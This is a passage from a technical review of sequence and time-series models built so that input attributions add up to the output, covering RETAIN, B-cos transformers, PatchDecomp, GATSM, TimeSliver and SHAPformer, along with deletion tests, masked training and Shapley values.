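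On forecasting benchmarks, CrossScaleNet had an average squared error of 0.342, close to iTransformer's 0.341 and well below the Temporal Fusion Transformer's 0.409. An earlier model by the same team, which produces no explanations, did slightly better (0.332).

### Chains of influence in patient records

The designs so far score inputs one at a time. In hospital data, an early measurement may matter because of what follows it. For example, a fall in blood pressure may lead to a drug that changes the heart rate. *Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) tries to trace such sequences.

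Their model borrows from RETAIN, an earlier recurrent model for patient records that gives one set of weights to visits and another to variables. Two LSTMs read the record in both directions. One produces a weight αₜ for each visit, and the other produces weights βₜ for the entries of the visit's vector. The β weights apply before a stack of transformer layers, and the α weights apply after it. From these, Li and Padman compute a score for variable i at visit t:

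C(t, i) = αₜ Σₖ βₜ,ₖ W_ki x(t, i)

W is the matrix that turns the raw measurements x into vectors. They then average the attention weights over all heads and layers into one matrix A, and define the influence of variable i at visit t on variable j at a later visit t′ as

I(t, i; t′, j) = C(t, i) · A(t, t′) · C(t′, j)

With scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and an attention weight of 0.2, for example, the influence is 0.04.

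Li and Padman tested the model on predicting kidney failure in 1,422 patients with kidney disease, who had eight visits over two years, and death in hospital during 65,366 intensive care stays. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. The model scored 0.960 for kidney failure and 0.950 for death, just ahead of an ordinary transformer's 0.955 and 0.948.

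They also ran deletion tests, masking the visits or variables with the highest, middle or lowest scores. The table shows the average absolute change in log odds for the kidney patients.

| Masked | Highest scores | Middle scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Three visits | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| One variable | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Five variables | 1.43 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

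The order is right in every row, and the intensive care results were similar. This is decent evidence that the scores rank visits and variables sensibly. It doesn't show that the scores' sizes or signs are right, because the test uses only their ranking and ignores the direction of the change. Li and Padman also filled in missing values before training, so a masked visit may not resemble anything the model learned from.

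The chains are much less well supported. The deletion tests cover visits and variables separately, but not the influence of one measurement on another. The formula for C also leaves out the transformer layers, even though removing those layers lowered the model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) by 0.10 on the kidney data.

The matrix A also has an entry for each pair of visits but none for pairs of variables, so every chain between the same two visits uses the same attention weight. If blood pressure has the highest score at one visit and heart rate has the highest at the next, the formula gives them a strong link, whether or not the model connects the two. Multiplying scores also loses their signs, so two measurements that both lower the predicted risk form a positive chain.

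Li and Padman acknowledge that the chains are statistical associations, not causal pathways, and that averaging attention may hide what individual heads do. A direct test would alter the early blood pressure and check whether the later heart rate's effect on the prediction changes by the amount the chain implies.

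## Can a sequence model be built so that contributions add up to the output?

Several sequence models split their output exactly into contributions from parts of the input, and some lose little accuracy by doing so. These contributions satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the output, but removing an input may still change the output by much more or much less than its contribution. The change equals the contribution for every removal only if no input affects another input's contribution, and most of these models get part of their accuracy from such effects.

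### Attention over unmixed inputs

In the models behind the 2019 dispute, a recurrent network mixed information across the words before an attention layer averaged the results. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), an earlier model for patient records, leaves the inputs unmixed and uses recurrent networks only to compute the attention weights. It isn't a transformer, but several later designs use the same idea.

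A patient's record is a series of visits, and each visit is a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The input xⱼ for visit j has one entry per possible code, which is 1 if the code is present and 0 if it isn't. RETAIN then makes its prediction in five steps:

1. It multiplies xⱼ by a learned matrix to get a vector vⱼ. Each code k has its own column eₖ in the matrix, so vⱼ is the sum of the columns for the codes present.
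2. A recurrent network reads the visits from latest to earliest, and a softmax turns its outputs into one weight αⱼ per visit.
3. A second recurrent network reads the visits in the same order and produces a vector βⱼ for each, with entries between −1 and 1.
4. The model adds up the visits under both sets of weights: c = Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ).
5. A linear layer, Wc + b, gives the raw scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

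Once α and β are known, everything from the codes to the raw score is linear. The contribution of code k at visit j is therefore

ω(j, k) = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) xⱼₖ

If the vectors have only one entry, with e = 2, W = 1.5, β = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the code contributes 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.2 to the raw score. A negative β would make the same code lower the risk. All the contributions plus b add up exactly to the raw score. Li and Padman's Chain-of-Influence uses nearly the same formula, but its transformer layers sit between the two sets of weights, so its scores don't add up this way.

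Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on predicting heart failure, using records of 14.4 million visits by 263,683 patients from the US health system Sutter Health. They report that it was much more accurate than traditional models, such as logistic regression on counts of codes, and about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network, so making the contributions readable sacrificed almost no accuracy on this task.

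### Completeness without agreement

The formula for ω holds α and β fixed, but both depend on the codes. Suppose kidney disease raises a patient's risk only if the patient later takes a certain drug. RETAIN can learn this by making β large for the kidney visit when the drug appears, while the drug's column stays close to zero. The kidney code then gets nearly all the contribution and the drug almost none, even though deleting the drug would remove the extra risk.

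The simplest case is a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ and x₂. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6. Treating x₂ as a weight on x₁ attributes all 6 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Treating x₁ as a weight on x₂ does the reverse, and Shapley values split the 6 evenly. All three attributions satisfy completeness, but removing either input (setting it to 0) makes the output 0.

| Contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Predicted fall without x₁ | Predicted fall without x₂ | Predicted fall without both |
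|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 and 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Actual fall | 6 | 6 | 6 |

No row matches the actual falls, and no other pair of numbers would. The last attribution is correct for both single removals but fails completeness.

A short argument shows which models escape the problem:

1. Suppose the contributions predict the effect of every possible removal exactly.
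2. Removing all the inputs then lowers the output by the sum of all contributions.
3. Removing all the inputs except i lowers it by the same sum without i's contribution.
4. The contribution of i is therefore the difference between the output with only i present and the output with nothing present. No other input can affect that difference.
5. The output is therefore a constant plus a separate function of each input, which makes the model additive.

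Exact agreement for all removals is therefore possible only in an additive model. Leemann and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, transformers can't be additive, so a standard transformer can't achieve exact agreement. If the definition of agreement allows a tolerance, a model can still have small interactions.

How badly a code's contribution in RETAIN mispredicts the effect of deleting that code depends on where the code sits in the record. RETAIN's networks process visits from latest to earliest, so βⱼ depends on visit j and the visits after it. Deleting a code from the oldest visit leaves the β of every other visit unchanged and changes their α only through the softmax normalization. Deleting a code from the latest visit can change every weight in the record. The contributions of recent codes are therefore probably a worse guide to the effect of deleting them, even though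 Choi and colleagues chose the backward order partly so that recent visits would receive more attention.

RETAIN has one advantage over models of sensor data because deleting a code from a visit usually leaves an ordinary visit, like those the model saw in training.

### A whole transformer as one matrix

RETAIN is linear once its weights are known. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, extend this property to every part of a transformer. They call a function dynamic linear if it multiplies its input by a matrix that itself depends on the input:

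y = W(x) x

An attention layer already has this form, since it multiplies its input by the value matrix and then by the attention weights, which depend on the input. If every other layer has it too, multiplying all the layers' matrices together gives a single matrix for the whole network, which also depends on the input. The contribution of xᵢ to an output is then xᵢ times the matrix entry for that input and output.

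Completeness is fairly easy to get this way. Many ordinary networks are dynamic linear apart from their bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. But Böhle and colleagues warn that an exact linear summary need not be interpretable, because the contributions in ordinary networks are very noisy. They therefore replace linear operations with B-cos transforms, which reduce the output when the input a and the weights w point in different directions:

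B-cos(a; w) = |cos(a, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀa

Here ŵ is w rescaled to length 1. With B = 1, the operation is linear. With a larger B, a unit can produce a large output only if its weights closely match the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

The same mechanism breaks agreement even within one unit. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and a = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. All of it comes from the first input, because the second has a weight of zero. Removing the second input raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so an input with a contribution of zero was lowering the output by 1.2.

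Böhle and colleagues applied the design to image transformers. They tested it on grids of four pictures from different classes, measuring how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the picture of that class. The built-in contributions scored 2.47 times as high as attention rollout, the best post hoc method they tested. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, the built-in contributions scored about twice as high as rollout. These comparisons are fair in one important respect, because every method explained the same network.

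The effect on accuracy is less clear. In the B-cos researchers' own experiments, their transformers did at least as well as ordinary ones in almost every configuration. But the researchers trained all the models with a simple procedure on features from a fixed convolutional network, and they caution that transformers are very sensitive to training choices. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* lists a B-cos transformer with 74.4% accuracy on ImageNet and two ordinary transformers of similar size with 81.1% and 83.6%. The design may therefore lose little accuracy compared with a modest baseline but several percentage points compared with a well-trained one.

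Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) brought the design to language models in *B-cos LM*. They took trained models such as BERT, removed every bias term, replaced the linear layers with B-cos transforms (with B = 1.5) and then trained the result on a classification task. Removing the biases is necessary for completeness because otherwise the output is W(x)x + b(x), with no obvious way to divide b(x) among the words.

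Accuracy fell by about 1% on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.21% on film reviews. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, averaged over removals of 10% to 90% of the words.

| Attribution | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| Best post hoc method, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Attention weights, B-cos BERT | 33.5 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
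| Best post hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they compare scores for the same network. Sufficiency was negative on all three datasets (−1.3, −3.0 and −4.9), so the model was on average more confident when given only the top-ranked words than when given the whole text.

Wang and colleagues also joined texts from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the part from the class being explained, a test that doesn't require deleting any text. The built-in scores did best on news topics and hate speech. On film reviews, Shapley value sampling on ordinary BERT scored slightly higher, 71.3 against 70.3, so their claim that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful is a little too strong.

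In B-cos BERT, W(x)x holds the weights fixed, whereas multiplying each input by its gradient accounts for how a small change in a word would alter them. On news topics, W(x)x had a comprehensiveness of 64.2, and the gradient version only 26.9. Contributions that ignore changes in the weights can therefore still rank words well, though comprehensiveness doesn't test whether the sizes of those contributions are accurate.

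### Keeping the parts of the input separate

B-cos transformers let every layer mix the inputs and then untangle the result through one large matrix. The Hindered Transformer, the model that *Disentangling Visual Transformers* introduces, prevents most of the mixing instead. An image transformer cuts a picture into patches and adds a class token, an extra vector that gathers information for the final decision. In the Hindered Transformer, attention updates only the class token, and the feed-forward block updates only the patches:

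class token ← class token + attention(class token, patches)

each patch ← patch + feedforward(patch)

Patches never receive information from one another, and the class token never passes through a nonlinear layer. The class token in the last layer is therefore its starting value plus a sum of vectors, one for each patch in each layer. Applying the final linear classifier to each vector gives its contribution to the output. The starting value and the bias terms don't belong to any particular patch, so the model divides them evenly among all the patches.

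Separating the patches lowers accuracy considerably. The base version reached 75.0% on ImageNet, against 81.1% and 83.6% for the two ordinary transformers. It averaged neighbouring patches between layers, and without this step it reached only 71.5%. In a different version, merging neighbouring patches with a learned convolution raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the convolution also mixed the patches' information and blurred the contributions.

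The built-in contributions beat two post hoc methods on the same network. In an insertion test on ImageNet that started from a blank image, they scored 0.57, compared with 0.49 for GradCAM (a gradient method) and 0.40 for rollout. But the patches interact through the attention weights. From the second layer on, the class token that sets these weights contains information from every patch, so removing one patch changes the contributions of the others.

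*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026), a forecasting model, has fewer such interactions. It cuts each variable's history into patches, for instance one per day, and passes each patch separately through a small network. A single attention layer then combines them, and a linear map produces the forecast. Because nothing nonlinear follows the attention layer, the forecast splits into one contribution per patch. A user can see, for example, how much yesterday's prices and tomorrow's expected demand each added to an electricity price forecast.

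PatchDecomp computes its queries only from the position of the future patch and fixed facts such as a product's category, so the attention score of a past patch doesn't depend on the other past patches. Within each head, patches interact only through softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1. SLALOM has the same form, but Leemann and colleagues fitted it to transformers that were already trained, whereas PatchDecomp is itself the forecasting model.

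This makes the gap between the contributions and the effect of masking predictable. Suppose one head gives three patches weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are 10, 6 and 4 euros. The contributions are then 5, 1.8 and 0.8 euros, which add up to 7.6. Subtracting the first patch's contribution leaves 2.6, but masking that patch gives 5.2, because the other two weights double to 0.6 and 0.4. Anyone who has the weights can calculate this result without running the model again, by dividing 2.6 by 1 − 0.5.

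Two complications remain. PatchDecomp first rescales each variable by its average and spread over the look-back window, then reverses this for the forecast. Changing the raw values in one patch therefore also slightly affects the other patches. PatchDecomp also adds the fixed facts to every patch before the nonlinear network, and Tomioka and Yoshimura acknowledge that they can't give these facts their own contributions.

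In five electricity markets, PatchDecomp had a lower squared error than the Temporal Fusion Transformer in two and a higher one in three, with differences of up to about 11%. Results on standard benchmarks varied more. It did best on hourly readings from one electricity transformer, but on readings taken every 15 minutes its squared error was about 0.57, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for a simple linear model at comparable horizons.

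Tomioka and Yoshimura also took the 5% to 15% of inputs with the highest contributions and replaced them with each variable's average. In all five markets, this changed the forecast more than replacing random patches did, and more than the Temporal Fusion Transformer's forecast changed when they used its weights to choose the inputs. The comparison with random patches is better evidence because it uses the same model. PatchDecomp also highlighted roughly the same patches when retrained from different random starting points, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer's pattern varied considerably in some markets.

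### One function per variable

A contribution per patch can't show which hour mattered. The Generalized Additive Time Series Model, or GATSM, gives a contribution to every variable at every time step. Kim, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, start from an earlier model called NATM, which learns a separate function f for each variable m at each step u and adds the results:

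output = Σᵤ Σₘ fᵤₘ(xᵤₘ)

NATM is additive, so it satisfies agreement. But it needs a fixed number of steps and can't learn that one reading matters more because of another. GATSM instead learns one function per variable, uses it at every step, and multiplies the results by attention weights. With a single head, the output at time t is

output = Σᵤ Σₘ a(t, u) · fₘ(xᵤₘ) · wₘ

Each term in the sum is a contribution. The model stays small because all variables share the same 100 basic functions, combined in different proportions for each variable. The weight a(t, u) depends on all variables at steps t and u, and softmax also makes it depend on every other step in the history. GATSM therefore has completeness without agreement, for the same reason as RETAIN.

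The functions fₘ are useful because one can plot them. In a model of particulate pollution in Beijing, the curve for sulphur dioxide showed predicted pollution falling once sulphur dioxide passed a certain level, although high values normally accompany bad air. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model had too few examples in that range, or that other variables interfered. The curve is implausible, but it shows how the model treats sulphur dioxide before attention scales the result, which someone checking the model needs to know.

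Their reading of the attention weights is less convincing. They conclude that pollution depends on its initial and recent states because the weights were largest for the first and last steps of the day. But transformers often put excess weight on the first position even when it adds nothing. The plot of average weights can't show whether that happened here, but GATSM's contributions could, since they multiply the weight by what the step contains.

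GATSM is also slower than a transformer. On intensive care records, it processed 4,900 patients per second, compared with the transformer's 161,900. GATSM's speed is still enough for most hospital uses.

### A decomposition with no weights to redistribute

TimeSliver goes further, because its exact contributions don't affect one another at all. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, designed it for classifying time series. It is a convolutional model, not a transformer, and has no attention layer. It describes every short segment of the series in two ways:

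1. A convolution turns segment k into a vector of q learned features. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix Q with one row per segment.
2. The model also sorts every value into one of n bins, such as "low" or "high", separately for each variable. Zₖᵢ is the share of segment k's steps that fall into bin i. This gives a matrix Z, also with one row per segment.
3. It multiplies the two matrices: P = ZᵀQ.
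4. A linear layer turns P into a raw score for each class.

The product in step 3 adds up over segments:

Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ Zₖᵢ Qₖⱼ

Entry (i, j) is thus the total of feature j over the whole series, with more weight on segments where bin i is common. The size of P doesn't depend on the length of the series. If the linear layer has weights wᵢⱼ, and we leave out its constant term, the score for a class is

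ŷ = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ ( Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ Zₖᵢ Qₖⱼ )

The expression in brackets is the contribution of segment k. It contains only that segment's rows of Z and Q, so dropping the segment from the sum lowers the score by exactly this amount and leaves every other contribution unchanged. Dropping several segments lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. For this kind of removal, TimeSliver has both completeness and agreement.

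Deleting a time step from the input is slightly different because segments overlap. With a segment length of seven, one step belongs to up to seven segments, and deleting it changes all of them. Setting the step to zero doesn't remove it, because zero also falls into a bin. Pandey and colleagues overlook this in their argument for completeness, which assumes that a series of zeros has a score of zero.

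They also don't report the exact contributions. For each pair (i, j), they separate the terms that support the class from those that oppose it, and divide each group by its largest value across segments. They then multiply by the size of wᵢⱼ and sum over the pairs. This is meant to stop segments with large values from dominating, but the resulting scores no longer add up to the output.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose there are two segments and two pairs, both with a weight of 1.

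| | Pair A | Pair B | Exact contribution | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Segment 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

The first segment contributes nearly twice as much as the second, but their normalised scores are equal because the division gives pairs A and B equal weight.

Pandey and colleagues tested the scores on four synthetic datasets. In the first, the class depends on whether the frequencies of two hidden waves add up to more than a threshold. The next two contain hidden rising and falling stretches, in one variable or several, and the last contains a hidden stretch with unusually low variance. The table gives AUPRC for finding the hidden steps. Attention tracing measures importance using the attention weights of a transformer.

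| Scores | Wave frequencies | Trends, one variable | Trends, several variables | Low variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver, normalised | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| TimeSliver, positive and negative terms not separated | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Attention tracing | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

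Attention tracing did no better than random scores, even though the transformer it was applied to classified three of the datasets perfectly. TimeSliver did far better, but the second row scores lower than the first on three of the four datasets, although it is closer to the exact decomposition. The exact contributions are faithful by construction, so a lower AUPRC can't mean that they misdescribe the model. The model may use steps outside the hidden pattern, or evidence for and against a class may cancel out within the pattern. The normalised scores are better at locating the pattern, which is a different task from showing what the model computed.

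On three real datasets, Pandey and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked steps, retrained several models on them and measured accuracy. TimeSliver's scores narrowly came first each time. On brain recordings for classifying sleep stages, for example, the area under the accuracy curve was 83.99 for TimeSliver and 83.19 for integrated gradients. Like remove-and-retrain, this test shows which steps carry useful information, but not which ones the original model used.

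Pandey and colleagues report that TimeSliver's accuracy was within 2% of the best competing models across 26 standard classification datasets, and that its overall average of 75.6% was the highest in their main comparison. It trailed by more on audio datasets, where it reached 55.2% and the best method reached 63.3%. In the interpretability study, it also trailed the best alternatives, scoring 0.72 against 0.78 on sleep stages and 0.88 against 0.93 on engine faults.

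### What agreement costs

The designs differ in how much one input can change another's contribution, and each restriction rules out something a model could otherwise learn.

| Design | What can change an input's contribution | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | Other codes, through both sets of weights | Nonlinear processing of the weighted sum |
| B-cos transformers | Any other input, in every layer | Bias terms and the usual nonlinear layers |
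| Hindered Transformer | Other patches, through the attention weights | Exchange of information between patches |
| GATSM | Other variables and steps, through the attention weights | Most interactions between variables |
| PatchDecomp | Other patches, through softmax and rescaling | Any other interaction between patches |
| TimeSliver, exact contributions | Nothing outside the segment | All interactions between separate segments |
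| NATM | Nothing | All interactions |

Only the last two avoid the problem of the product x₁x₂, because they can't compute such a product when the two inputs lie in different segments or cells. Pandey and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this for TimeSliver. They generated series whose class depends on products of values from opposite ends of the series, and TimeSliver reached a balanced accuracy of 0.76, against 0.77 for the best model and 0.68 for a transformer. They credit this to a fully connected layer after P. If that layer is nonlinear, the exact decomposition doesn't apply to the model they tested. If it is linear, the score contains no such products, and the model must have used some other clue to the class. Their synthetic tests of attribution don't settle which is true, since none of them clearly needs an interaction between distant segments.

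Kim and colleagues compare additive models with GATSM and a transformer on the same data, so their results give a better idea of how much predictive performance a model loses when its contributions must add up to the output. The neural basis model in the table is additive and receives only the latest time step. R² is the share of the variation that a model explains. NATM has no results on the hospital data because those records vary in length.

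| Task and measure | Neural basis model, latest step | NATM, all steps | GATSM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution (R²) | 0.301 | 0.548 | 0.583 | 0.711 |
| Rainfall (R²) | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Energy use (R²) | 0.330 | 0.304 | 0.493 | 0.263 |
| Type of star or galaxy (accuracy) | 0.388 | 0.452 | 0.570 | 0.679 |
| Hand signals (accuracy) | 0.189 | 0.878 | 0.956 | 0.967 |
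| Abnormal heart sounds (AUROC) | 0.716 | 0.724 | 0.843 | 0.690 |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.852 | – | 0.853 | 0.844 |
| Sepsis (AUROC) | 0.799 | – | 0.797 | 0.789 |

GATSM beat NATM on all six tasks where both ran, so letting inputs affect one another's contributions improves predictions. The transformer did better than GATSM on air pollution, rainfall, astronomy and hand signals, which Kim and colleagues attribute to interactions that GATSM can't represent. GATSM clearly beat the transformer on energy use and heart sounds, but those datasets are small (137 and 409 series), and the larger transformer probably overfitted.

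On the two hospital tasks, however, an additive model that used only the latest measurements did as well as the transformer. In the models with attention, the contributions did not add up exactly to the output, and the predictions were no better. It makes sense to try an additive model first and to accept interactions only if they improve accuracy.

Some additive models also give interactions their own scores. Kim and colleagues mention GA2M, an extension for tabular data that adds a function for each chosen pair of inputs. In the product example, the pair would get a score of 6 and each input alone would get 0. Removing either input, or both, subtracts the 6 once, so all three predictions are correct. The large number of pairs makes this approach difficult. A day of hourly readings for three variables has 72 cells and 2,556 pairs, and the 32,768 cells of the load forecaster in the first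 section would have about 537 million pairs.

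## Can a transformer be trained so that removing an input is a fair test?

Removing an input can be a fair test if training included the same kind of removal. When training hides random parts of the input, the model learns to predict without them, so a test that hides them doesn't give it an unfamiliar kind of input. In most experiments, training this way has reduced accuracy only slightly. It also makes exact Shapley values practical to compute for a forecasting model, though these values still depend on how the model hides inputs and don't always predict the effect of removing one.

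### Learning to predict without an input

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example of what goes wrong without such training. Suppose BERT learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and someone measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. The result depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the rating data, so that output comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings.

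Hase and colleagues accept that the change in output is still a fact about this particular model. But they argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, and that here much of it reflects chance.

Their remedy is to add a second copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice between deleting words, masking them or setting their vectors to zero also made almost no difference to the test.

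Comprehensiveness scores often fell after this training. For LIME on a set of yes/no questions, the score fell from 52.0 to 36.3. Hase and colleagues argue that high scores are easier to get with an ordinary model, because unfamiliar inputs can easily push its confidence to 0 or 1. Some of the high scores that researchers report for ordinary models may therefore come from unusual outputs on altered text.

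What a model learns from random masking has an exact description. If training minimises squared error and picks the hidden inputs without regard to their values, the best possible prediction from the visible inputs S is the average outcome y over all cases that share them:

f(S) = E[ y | x_S ]

For example, suppose load is 6 GW on holidays and 9 GW on other days, and one day in ten is a holiday. With the holiday flag hidden, the best forecast is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.7 GW. If the visible date falls in a period when half the days are holidays, the best forecast is 7.5 GW. Hiding an input therefore averages the forecast over the values that input could have, weighted by how likely they are given the visible inputs, which no fixed stand-in value can do.

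### A language model built for deletion tests

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) develops this idea into a general recipe. Models like BERT are originally trained with masks, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, and they may lose the ability to handle masks when later trained on a specific task. A deletion test can mask up to 100% of the words. The recipe therefore leaves half of each training batch intact and, for each text in the other half, masks a random percentage of the words, from 0% to 100%, chosen at random.

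With this training, RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, did as well on complete texts as an ordinary version across 16 datasets, though it needed more passes through the data. A larger RoBERTa trained less reliably on two sets of artificial reasoning puzzles, where up to three of five runs were unstable.

The researchers then checked whether the model had learned to handle masks. When every word is masked, only the length of the text is left, so a model that can handle masks should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The ordinary RoBERTa did worse, while the new version matched that baseline. The researchers also compared the model's internal vectors on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. A statistical test found no consistent difference, except on a few datasets when every word was masked. This can't prove that the masked inputs resembled the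 model's training data, but few other deletion studies have checked this.

In the deletion test, they masked the top-ranked words, recomputed the attribution, masked the next group, and so on. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. A score of 0 means the attribution is no better than random, and 100 means performance falls immediately to its fully masked level. The table gives scores for short movie reviews. A signed attribution separates words that support a class from words that oppose it.

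| Attribution | Score |
|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order of masking | 187.3 |
| Masking one word at a time, signed | 171.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 |
| Masking one word at a time, unsigned | 54.9 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 |
| Plain gradient, unsigned | 40.4 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 |

Signed attributions can score above 100 because they remove the evidence for the right answer and leave the evidence against it, which pushes the model towards the wrong class. The search ranks first partly because it optimises the quantity that the test measures. Gradient times input did worse than random, which is more surprising.

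Madsen and colleagues can't say how much their training improved the attributions, since the same test isn't valid on an ordinary model. Their model also doesn't produce an attribution of its own. It makes attributions cheap to check, and therefore cheap to optimise. (Steerling-8B, a language model in the next section, also relies on masks.)

### Does masked training remove the bias?

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies how missing inputs push medical models towards particular answers. In one example, an image transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but answered "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible. The paper measures this bias as the KL divergence between the model's class frequencies on damaged and intact inputs, which is 0 if the frequencies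 are the same.

Training on inputs with half their parts missing reduced this measure to 0.0007 on the brain scans, but it was still 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions. XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, accepts missing values directly, but using this feature made the bias worse on two datasets. A linear correction of the model's outputs that takes little compute often worked as well as retraining or better, particularly with a separate correction for each share of missing inputs.

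These results are a reason not to assume that a model handles missing inputs well just because it accepts them. But the measure also counts some correct behaviour as bias. If 60% of patients are healthy and a scan is almost entirely missing, the best guess is "healthy". A model that always made this guess would call 100% of such scans healthy and have a divergence of 0.51, even though no better guess was available. A model that has learned the averages described above should therefore not score zero when most of the input is missing.

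### Dividing the output between inputs

Fair removals don't by themselves give each input a score, because the effect of removing an input depends on which others are present. Shapley values deal with this by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [ f(inputs before i in order π, and i) − f(inputs before i in order π) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders. Many orders share the same set of earlier inputs, and counting the orders for each set gives the weights in the subset formula from the first section.

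Suppose a model outputs 0 with no input, 4 with only A, 2 with only B and 10 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 − 0 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B, then A | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

A alone accounts for 4, and B alone for 2. The other 4 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley values split it equally.

No other rule has all four of these properties: the values satisfy completeness, interchangeable inputs get equal values, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for the sum of two models are the sums of their values. These are good reasons to call the division fair, but none of them requires an input's value to equal the drop in output when that input is removed. Removing A lowers the output by 8, although A's value is 6, and removing B lowers it by 6, although B's value is 4.

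Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The load forecaster that Hertel and colleagues study receives 2,184 numbers, covering a week of past load and six other variables for both that week and the next. PermutationSHAP, a standard approximation, tries only ten orders of the inputs, each forwards and backwards, and replaces removed inputs with values from 100 random draws from other data. It still needs 2,184 × 10 × 2 × 100 = 4,368,000 model runs to explain one forecast. Because it replaces inputs independently, it also creates impossible weeks in which Friday noon follows Monday midnight.

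Grouping inputs greatly reduces the number of subsets. If each day of the past week's load is one group and each of the six other variables is its own group, there are 13 groups and 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets. A model that can run directly on any subset needs only one run for each, with no random draws.

### SHAPformer

SHAPformer, which Hertel and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, is a transformer designed to run on any of these subsets. It forecasts the next 168 hours from the previous 168, and works like this:

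1. At each hour, the model turns every variable into its own vector. An attention layer combines them into one vector for the hour. To hide a variable, the model sets its attention score to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a weight of zero.
2. An encoder processes the past hours and a decoder processes the future ones. To hide a day of past load, the model blocks attention to all 24 of its hours in both parts.
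3. During training, each group has a 50% chance of being hidden in each example.
4. To explain a forecast, the model runs on all 8,192 subsets and combines the outputs into Shapley values.

For instance, if three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, hiding the first changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The other weights grow, as in any softmax layer, but here the model has trained with the larger weights. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) had already used the same kind of masking to drop image patches.

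In the last step, SHAPformer uses a variant called Owen values. It first treats the whole week of load as one input alongside the six variables, then divides the load's share among the seven days.

The table compares SHAPformer with an ordinary transformer and with the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which selects variables with softmax weights. WindowSHAP is a sampling method that uses the same 13 groups. The error is the root mean squared error on real load data.

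| Model and attribution | Error (MW) | Training (hours) | Time per explanation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, selection weights | 390.8 | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| Transformer, PermutationSHAP | 263.1 | 0.26 | 484.34 |
| Transformer, WindowSHAP | 263.1 | 0.26 | 3.54 |
| SHAPformer, exact values for groups | 265.9 | 3.46 | 0.60 |

The 2.8 MW difference between SHAPformer and the transformer could easily be chance. The preprint by Hertel and colleagues gives standard deviations of 9.6 and 9.1 MW over five training runs. On electricity prices, SHAPformer did best, with an error of 33.00 euros per MWh against 34.52 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer and 35.79 for the ordinary transformer. This result is impressive, since independent 50% masks leave all 13 groups visible in only one in 8,192 training examples.

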